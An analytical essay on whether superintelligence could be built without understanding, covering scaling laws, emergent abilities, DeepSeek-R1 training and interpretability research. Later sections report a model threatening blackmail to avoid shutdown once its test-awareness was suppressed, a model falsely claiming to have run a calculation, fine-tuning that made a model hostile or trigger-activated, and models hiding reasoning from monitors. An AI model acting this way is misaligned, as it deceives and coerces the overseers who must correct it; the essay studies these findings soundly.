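These are good reasons to think that engineers will do a lot of the design themselves, but weaker reasons to think that they must understand what they make. Trial and error is part of what Byrnes calls the usual engineering approach, and people can direct a search very well without knowing how its products work. Dog breeders got the dogs they wanted for centuries before anyone knew about genes. In *The Selfish Machine*, which is about whether AI systems will evolve to be selfish, Boudry and Friederich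 similarly note that intelligent people with foresight choose which AI systems survive, which was never true of wild animals. But people can have foresight about what they want without having a theory of how to get it.

In Byrnes's table comparing evolution with AI development, the engineers understand the learning algorithm, which corresponds to the genome, but they needn't understand everything the trained model has learned. So the dispute is partly about how much people have to understand. Byrnes thinks they will have to work out how a mind learns, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a search could find even that for them.

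### The argument after language models

Language models fit the evolution analogy better than Byrnes expected AGI to. Gradient descent does the searching, people can't interpret most of what it has found, and the trained network usually answers questions with its parameters fixed. In 2021, Byrnes granted that training had given OpenAI's GPT-3, then a leading model, a lot of knowledge and some ability to figure things out, but he thought it couldn't keep building new knowledge without more training.

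Byrnes had two reasons to doubt that later models would overcome this. First, a model that already has a textbook's contents in its parameters gains little from learning how to study the book, so training that rewards stored knowledge may not reward the ability to learn. Second, the builders would have to solve the same problem twice, because gradient descent would need to build an understanding of the world in the parameters, and the trained network would then need its own, quite different way to keep building it. Byrnes admitted that this was probably the weakest step in that part of his argument.

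The models of 2025 and 2026 can work out far more than GPT-3 could without any change to their parameters, which counts against him. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is very close to the weakness he had described. He expected AGI to need learning algorithms that nobody had invented yet, so he will have been wrong about the analogy if models of this kind become AGI without any new way of learning.

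Byrnes still rejected the analogy in 2023. In an answer to a question titled *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, he wrote that evolution was "mostly designing a within-lifetime learning algorithm". One reason he had given earlier was that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store what an adult knows. He contrasted his view with that of Steven Pinker and other psychologists who think learning during a lifetime matters less, and placed Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to Pinker.

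This disagreement affects which row of the compute table matters. If Byrnes is right, evolution's main achievement was a learning algorithm, and training a model is more like bringing up a child. Cotra's figure for a human brain up to the age of 32 is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, only about ten times what AlphaStar took. The hard part would be finding the right learning algorithm, and people might do that by thinking. If evolution also built many specialised abilities into the brain, training may have to find those abilities again, which could take much more computation.

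A more recent version of this dispute concerns Robert Wright's book *The God Test* (2026). According to maryjaneeyre, in *Read Wright*, Wright holds that language models came to think much as living things did, through trial and selection. A review on the site Finite Ape, also titled *The God Test*, objects that people designed language models to find meaning in text, and that Wright gives too little credit to the architecture, the objective and the research behind them. Both are partly right, since people design the training but not most of what the model learns. But natural selection had no designers, so the more credit the designers of language models deserve, the less evolution can tell us about AI.

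### Evolution stopped at us

The argument from evolution also has a gap, because natural selection produced human intelligence and superintelligence would have to go far beyond that. Chalmers fills the gap with a separate premise, that people will produce human-level AI by a method they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't such a method, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are, since people can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers admits that human intelligence might happen to be at a limit, with no easy path to anything smarter, but sees little reason to believe it.

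That seems sensible, but it is supported by experience with computers, not by evolution. Evolution proves that a process can produce human-level intelligence without understanding it. It doesn't show how likely people are to do the same or how hard they would find it, and it has never produced a superintelligence.

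## Can training produce abilities nobody planned?

A project overshoots if its builders aim for a somewhat better model and get a far more capable one. The record of machine learning is a better guide to how often this happens than evolution, which had no aims to overshoot. Developers can predict a model's average error quite well before they train it, but they often can't predict what it will be able to do.

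### What a scaling law predicts

The most widely used scaling law, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, has a form that Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022. In simpler letters, it is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>.

- *L* is the model's average error, or loss, in predicting the next token. For a single token, the error is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
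- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.
- *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.
- *A* and *B* set how much error a shortage of parameters or data adds, and *a* and *b* set how fast that extra error shrinks.

Researchers train small models, fit the five constants to the results, and use the formula to predict *L* for larger models. Suppose *E* is 1.7, *a* and *b* are both 0.3, and the shortages of parameters and data add 0.1 and 0.2, so that *L* is 2.0. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, each shortage adds half as much (10<sup>0.3</sup> is about 2), and *L* falls to 1.85. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much computation. The probability the model typically gives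 the right token, *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>, rises from 13.5% to 15.7%.

We can't tell from the formula which predictions improved, because *L* is an average over text as varied as recipes, football reports and computer code. If the model has learned to add, its predictions improve on only a tiny fraction of the tokens, so *L* barely changes.

The law is also less solid than it looks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares scaling laws with empirical laws such as Kepler's and Boyle's, but the two most influential studies of language models disagreed on how fast parameters should grow relative to data. The first, from 2020, held that parameters should grow much faster, so developers gave early models too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues found that in small models the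 law appears only after a lot of tuning. They saw no law with 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

A model's performance on specific tasks is harder to predict than its average error. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Some tasks also showed different trends in different laboratories' experiments. Models trained on the same data to the same average error tend to have the same abilities, but developers often don't know in advance what those abilities will be.

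### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues made the problem of unplanned abilities famous in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They plotted published test scores for several families of models against training compute, and called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On dozens of tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better.

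| Ability | First model to show it | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

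GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model failed at the last of these. They thought its architecture or training objective might be the cause and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without such a redesign, using about eight times as much compute. So experts have underestimated what scaling up an existing design would do.

The jumps might have looked less sharp if developers had trained models of more sizes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. There was no model between the last two sizes, so nobody knows how steep the rise was.

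### The metric objection

Suppose a task needs a 30-token answer that counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>30</sup>.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
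| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The model makes steadily fewer mistakes, but someone who looked only at the last column would see it go from nearly useless to mostly right. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the reported jumps come from scoring rules like this one. Their formula treats a model's errors as independent, which they admitted isn't really true, but it produced curves much like the published ones.

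"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. The researchers had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scores jumped with model size when the researchers counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing harsh scoring rules.

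Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that small models already assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores were close to chance. But this didn't let them predict when the scores would rise, and they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that they are more than the sum of their parts. This is more reassuring about forecasting than about consequences. A program with one wrong character may not run, so the difference between 4% and 74% matters to anyone who needs the program. And partial credit warns people of a coming ability only if they thought of the task before the model could do it.

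### Jumps that remain

Other researchers have found jumps that don't go away with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams by the probability each model gave to the correct option. Scores still rose sharply only once the model's average error fell below a certain point.

Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, and the split remained under a continuous score. So each model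 either learned the skill or failed to, but above a minimum size, the share that learned it rose gradually. Knowing the odds is of little help to the developer of a very large model, who can afford to train it only once.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that appeared suddenly during training. The researchers studied models whose developers had saved copies, called checkpoints, every 1,000 steps of a 143,000-step run. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied from run to run, though larger models tended to learn earlier. The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers gave the previous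 checkpoint the later one's attention patterns, it gained most of the ability.

Changes like this can be predictable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings but different random seeds, and recorded when a particular component formed in each. The timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to continue repeated patterns (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of training. But Howe had to know in advance which ability to look for and which component came before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that scoring rules explain some but not all of the reported jumps, which seems right.

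### What "emergence" should mean

Krakauer and colleagues think most of this debate misuses the word "emergent". They argue that in science, emergent properties allow a much shorter description of a system that still predicts what it will do. For example, an engineer can work out how water will flow through a pipe from bulk quantities such as pressure, without following individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change. They would call a language model's ability emergent only if researchers found a new and simpler organisation inside the network that accounted for it. They also point out that language models absorb an enormous amount of structure from human writing. If the training text is full of worked sums, training may in effect have programmed the model to add.

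This is a good reason not to find every surprise mysterious. But an ability can be unplanned without being emergent in their sense, because no one chose what the model would learn from trillions of tokens.

They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which is the use of a few compact concepts to solve many kinds of problem. A calculator is capable but not intelligent, and they think language models have shown emergent capability at best. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone, so a huge, inefficient collection of capabilities could still qualify. The distinction matters more for how suddenly a superintelligence could appear, because separate capabilities would probably arrive one by one, whereas a better general way of solving problems might improve many abilities at once.

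### Longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known recent surprise comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company gave a pre-trained model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the right format, but showed it no examples of good reasoning at this stage.

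For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer got a score:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer gets a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Right answers score about +1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. The update makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

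On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. At one point, it suddenly started writing "wait" more often when reconsidering a step.

This was less accidental than it sounds. DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and left out human examples in the hope that the model would find its own methods. Answers also jumped in length after 8,200 steps, when the developers doubled the maximum length. The developers wanted a model that reasoned better and got one, through methods nobody had written down. That fits the *not understood* sense of accident better than overshoot.

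Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new abilities or only draws out old ones. DeepSeek says the original model had already seen a great deal of written reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and gave them many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on one attempt, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128. After reinforcement learning, the models did better on single attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems, leading by about 9 percentage points in one case. The researchers concluded that the training had made good solutions more likely without adding new ones.

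A later experiment suggests how little a model can differ before and after reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that reinforcement learning had improved from 10% to 19.3% on AIME problems. They had the original model write the answers, but wherever the two models ranked different tokens first, they used the improved model's choice. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of it.

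Reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities, but apparently only near the edge of what it can already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained small models on artificial problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then let the models solve problems they had failed even with 128 attempts. On problems like those in pre-training, it only made the models succeed more reliably.

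The scoring formula helps explain this. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by training the models on a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond their limit, then doing more reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed that share.

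So this kind of training is unlikely to take a model far beyond its existing abilities in one step, though it may do so over many. But drawing out an ability the model already had can still surprise people, because tests can miss it. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, a tester who gives it five attempts has a 95% chance of seeing it fail every time.

### Narrow training, broad change

Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it supplied insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards, about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were harmful or hostile to humans; some said that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. When the users in the training examples asked for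 insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the wider change didn't occur.

Nobody planned this result, and it is strong evidence that developers can't reliably foresee the effects of a small amount of training. But the training mainly changed the model's inclinations rather than its abilities, so the result isn't evidence that abilities can increase suddenly.

### Could such surprises add up to superintelligence?

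A superintelligence would have to greatly exceed people in virtually every domain, and the jumps in ability recorded so far are small by comparison. GPT-3 learned to do arithmetic that a pocket calculator can do. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved enormously at competition problems, but its developers had rewarded it for that kind of work.

Many small jumps could cover that distance, but together they would probably look gradual. Suppose a model gains 1,000 abilities during training, each suddenly and at a random moment. With 143 checkpoints, about seven would appear between one checkpoint and the next, so overall improvement would look fairly smooth.

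The best reply is that abilities aren't independent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, though its rewards came from mathematics, coding and logic. Checking one's work helps with almost any task, and a more powerful general skill might improve hundreds of abilities together. Nobody has shown that such a skill can't appear suddenly, but if it did, it should improve results on almost any test.

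An unplanned superintelligence would surprise its builders only if their testing missed the change. A three-month training run with 143 evenly spaced checkpoints would have one about every 15 hours. The model would have to go from ordinary to superhuman between two checkpoints, or the tests would have to fail to detect it.

Tests can miss abilities that a model has. Wei and colleagues say we probably don't know everything that language models can do when given a few examples, and nobody tests for an ability they haven't thought of. Testers may also prompt the model in the wrong way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which later training drew out hidden abilities, so models with similar training compute ended up with very different scores. Some behaviour appears only under special conditions. In one of Betley's experiments,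 the model gave hostile answers only when the prompt contained a trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

These failures could easily hide one dangerous ability. They seem much less likely to hide superiority at nearly everything, including the programming and mathematics that developers test constantly. On this evidence, a single training run is very unlikely to turn a model well below human level into a superintelligence without anyone noticing. Smaller overshoots are much more plausible, and they would matter more if a model were already close to human level at most things, because it would need less improvement to become superintelligent. Testing each checkpoint would then reveal a superintelligence only after it existed.

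## How much is understood about why the methods work

Developers often can't predict a model's abilities, partly because they don't understand training well enough. But they understand some parts of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) far better than others.

| What people might want to know | Where knowledge stands |
|---|---|
| What the architecture and update rule are | Fully known, because people wrote them |
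| Which architectures, data and settings work well | Mostly a working recipe |
| How much a larger model's average error will fall | A predictive law, with no agreed explanation |
| How to adjust the step size for a larger network | A predictive law, partly derived from theory |
| How a trained network produces its answers | Explanations of isolated cases |

It is hard to explain why the methods work because billions of parameters affect one another and also depend on training text that nobody has found a simple way to describe. Missing data is not part of the problem, since a developer can record every parameter at every step of training. Simon and colleagues point out that few fast-moving sciences can measure their subject so completely.

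### A theory in progress

Simon and colleagues are optimistic about explaining deep learning, which makes their admissions more credible. They write that people still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles", and that theory plays little role in daily practice. They call work on large models "more alchemy than science" and think the mysteries may be deeper now than ten or twenty years ago.

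They nevertheless argue that a theory is emerging, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. It would describe bulk quantities such as a network's average error, not the path of every parameter. They offer five kinds of evidence:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, they can calculate the whole course of training for certain networks that only multiply and add, and these networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first.
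2. Infinitely large networks are easier to analyse than finite ones, and they behave in ways that real networks also do. Depending on how the builder scales the output, the network either develops new internal features or barely changes inside.
3. Some bulk quantities follow simple laws, such as the scaling laws.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of some of the settings that developers choose, such as the step size and the width of the network.
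5. Different networks often end up alike. When researchers gave two image generators with different architectures the same random noise, they got nearly identical pictures.

The one-parameter network described earlier shows what a full explanation looks like. Its parameter *w* started at 1 and settled at 3. Each step multiplies the distance from 3 by (1 − 8 × step size), so a step size of 0.05 closes 40% of the gap each time. With a step size of 0.25, *w* alternates between 1 and 5 forever, and with anything larger it moves further from 3 at every step. The 8 is the sharpness, which measures how quickly the slope of the error changes, and *w* settles only if the step size is below 2 divided by the sharpness.

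In experiments on real networks trained to classify images, the sharpness typically rose during training until it reached about 2 divided by the step size, then hovered there. Theorists can explain fairly precisely why it stops rising, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

Theory has helped developers most in choosing settings for large models. A company can't try twenty step sizes on a model it can afford to train only once. Finding the best step size on a small model and reusing it on the large one usually fails, because the best step size changes with the network's width (the number of units in each layer).

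Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and a training step raises every parameter by 0.01. The unit's output rises by 1. If the unit has 10,000 inputs, the same step raises its output by 100, which could easily ruin what the network has learned. Dividing the step size by 100 brings the change back to 1. More generally, theorists write

step size = base value × width<sup>*c*</sup>,

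and look for the exponent *c* that keeps training stable as the network grows. In this example *c* is −1. Real networks have several kinds of layer, and the starting values need adjusting too, but theorists have worked out a set of exponents that still lets very wide networks develop new features. They call it the maximal update parameterization.

Researchers tested the method on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. With the usual settings, wider networks needed smaller step sizes. With the new settings, the best step size stayed nearly constant, so developers could tune a small model and use the result for a large one. This is closer to designing a lens from the laws of optics than most of deep learning is. But the theory applies to infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. Developers also can't tell from a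 good step size whether the finished model will be able to do chemistry.

Developers relied on the scaling laws before anyone could explain them. Theorists have proposed several reasons why error falls in the way these laws describe, but none lets them reliably predict the exponents for realistic models. Simon and colleagues list this prediction among ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade.

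### Reasons to doubt that a theory will come

Sceptics say that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. Some people say the field needs a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both.

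They concede more to the objection that theorists understand only networks that are very primitive compared with language models. They expect explaining a whole language model to be "a heavy lift", and in the near term they hope for useful theories of small pieces. This matters for superintelligence because a theory of a small piece can help people build a model long before anyone can explain the whole. For example, the maximal update parameterization reduces the compute needed to tune large models, so it may bring more powerful models sooner without making them any better understood.

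Another objection is that a theory of parameters may never explain a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare their work to physics and accept that people will also need a biology and a psychology of models. They also consider that AI might explain itself before people do, but they think human experts are more likely to make the breakthroughs together with AI. That forecast could easily be wrong.

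### Reading a trained model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability already do this kind of "biology". They try to find out how a trained network produces its answers by examining the numbers inside it. They began by studying the network's individual units, often called neurons. In early image models, some neurons responded to recognisable things, such as wheels, but Amodei reports that most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. A model can hold more concepts than it has neurons if each concept uses its own combination of neurons.

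Researchers later learned to separate many of these combinations, which they call features. Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. Researchers have also traced a few circuits, or chains of features. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which helps activate "Austin". Amodei expects there to be millions of circuits, and in 2025 people were still finding them by hand.

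Asking the model how it got its answer would be much easier, but the reply may be false. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic researcher Josh Batson on a case in which a model claimed to have run a calculation, but the team's tools found no evidence that it had.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a newer tool called the Jacobian lens. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in the values partway through the network would affect the model's tendency to write each word, now or later. According to the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they average the effect over a thousand passages to remove the peculiarities of any one. They can then list the words the model is most disposed to write at any point, including words it never writes.

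In one test, the researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared on the list although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. This is strong evidence that Claude used the pattern to reach its answer, because replacing a pattern that merely accompanied the reasoning wouldn't have changed the answer.

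However, the patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently but lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps. In another experiment, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in perfect Spanish when asked to. The lens also works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds the steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

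Models may be easier to interpret than researchers have assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises work by the company Goodfire, which found that single neurons are fairly interpretable. Most had only one role that the researchers could name, and removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the average error by only 2.9%. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how well this carries over to their models. Labelling every neuron would also fall far short of explaining how billions of them produce a proof or a plan. Researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of a feature. Simon and colleagues cite *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) as one of a growing number of calls for firmer foundations.

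The two best-known company teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that such work has become more urgent, so the change doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, though it does make it less likely to come soon.

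### What the companies say

AI companies are quite open about not understanding how their models work. Anthropic's interpretability researchers write on their website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Amodei says people outside the field are right to be alarmed by this lack of understanding, which he calls "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that every leading laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI, though he was referring mainly to its effects on the world.

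It seems safe to believe the companies when they say they can't explain their products. Amodei had some reason to stress the problem, because he was arguing for more research on interpretability, which Anthropic hoped to turn into a commercial advantage. But a company doesn't usually gain by telling customers this, and Simon and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and research institutes, say much the same.

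### Can people build what they don't understand?

Many people draw a reassuring conclusion from all this ignorance:

1. People can build a machine only if they understand how it produces its results.
2. Nobody understands how a machine could produce superintelligent behaviour.
3. So nobody can build a superintelligence yet.

Simon and colleagues mention that the steam engine and the aeroplane were invented before the theory that explained them. Both examples count against the first premise, but less than people often suppose, because the inventors knew a good deal.

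In 1712, the ironmonger Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley, England. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed a piston into the partial vacuum. Scientists had shown some sixty years earlier that air presses hard on a vacuum, and in 1690 Denis Papin had described how condensing steam could move a piston. It isn't clear how much of this Newcomen had read, but he knew what every valve in his engine did.

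Neither he nor anyone else knew how much work a given amount of heat could do. Sadi Carnot took the decisive step towards an answer in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics followed around 1850. They imply that the largest share of heat an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the cold part) / (temperature of the hot part),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engine managed less than 1%, and he had no way of knowing how much better it could have been.

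The Wright brothers, who first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, had something closer to a predictive law. Engineers already calculated a wing's lift as

lift = *k* × area × speed<sup>2</sup> × *C*,

where *k* is a constant for air and *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle. The usual value of *k* was 0.005, with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. But the brothers' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. They built a small wind tunnel, measured *C* for as many as 200 model wings, and came to use a *k* of about 0.0033. Their 1903 aeroplane had about 510 square feet of wing. At 30 miles per hour, and with *C* at 0.5, the corrected formula gives 757 pounds of lift, just over the weight of the machine and its pilot. The old constant would have promised 1,148.

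The Wright brothers could measure *C* but couldn't derive it from the physics of air. Between 1902 and 1906, Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked out how to calculate the lift of simple wing sections, and Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory of whole wings in 1918. Simon and colleagues attribute the first aeroplanes to trial and error and inspiration from nature, which understates the role of the Wrights' measurements.

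Whether the first premise is true depends on what "understand" means. If it means having an explanatory theory, Newcomen's engine refutes it. Someone could reply that Newcomen and the Wrights still understood their machines in an ordinary sense, since they could say what each part was for. That is a good reply, and it means that these inventions don't show that people can build a machine whose parts they can't explain. But language models do show this. Nobody can say what most of a model's parameters are for, and the model can still write a working program. To this extent Amodei is right that the situation is unusual, at least for machines. (Medicine has better precedents: doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain.)

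The premise is much more plausible if "understand" means having a working recipe and a way to measure whether a change helps. But then the shortage of theory is not enough to support the second premise. Defending it would require showing that no existing recipe, and no improvement people could find by trial and error, leads to superintelligence.

The best argument that superintelligence must be engineered from known principles is that machines that are harder to build need deeper theory, though this argument has lost some of its force as language models have improved. Rudolf Diesel drew on Carnot's work when he designed his engine in the 1890s, and nobody would try to design a modern airliner with the Wrights' methods. Superintelligence might similarly be beyond the reach of trial and error. But researchers once had much the same reason to expect that trial and error would fail to produce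 machines that could write essays and computer programs, and language models now do both.

### Building a machine and making it safe

Predicting what a machine will do takes more understanding than building it, and how much more is needed to make it safe is disputed. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by VentureBeat, warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system whose inner workings they don't fully understand. He points out that people judge most technologies by whether they perform reliably in real conditions. History partly supports his view. Nineteenth-century engineers made steam power safer largely through safety valves, pressure tests and inspections, but they learned much of this from boiler explosions that killed thousands of people.

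Testing also works better for boilers than for AI models, because a boiler behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Anthropic's researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude never attempted blackmail, but the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. When the researchers suppressed such patterns and reran the scenario, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the ordinary test may have depended partly on recognising that it was a test.

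Partial understanding also helped in this case, because the lens revealed something the test alone had missed. In another exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Researchers can therefore catch some problems without a complete theory, but they would need to understand much more to show that a model has no problems left.

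Meanwhile, simpler ways of checking models are getting less reliable. Developers often read the reasoning a model writes out before answering, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. VandeHei and Allen quote Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety work, as saying that checking models for unintended goals "is starting to get really hard".

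In 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei would bet strongly only that it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If AI arrives that early and interpretability takes that long, people will build such systems several years before they can reliably check them.

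## Do present methods suffice, or is an idea missing?

People can build machines they don't understand, but their present methods may not be enough to build superintelligence. "Present methods" can mean training the same kind of model with more computation and data, or it can mean everything AI companies do, including the many small improvements they make each year. Someone can expect the first to fail and the second to succeed, so people who disagree about whether "scaling is enough" may expect much the same future.

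A missing idea could also be a design change that works for reasons nobody understands. In 2020 the Google researcher Noam Shazeer tested variations on one part of the transformer and found that several worked better than the original. He offered no explanation, attributing their success to "divine benevolence". Many language models now use one of these variations. If superintelligence needs more ideas of this kind, people could find them by trial and error and still not know the principles of intelligence.

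### What researchers expect

In a survey that sceptics often cite, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 20% were students. Some 67% named academia as their main affiliation and 19% named corporate research, so few of them can have trained the largest models. Respondents could also skip topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

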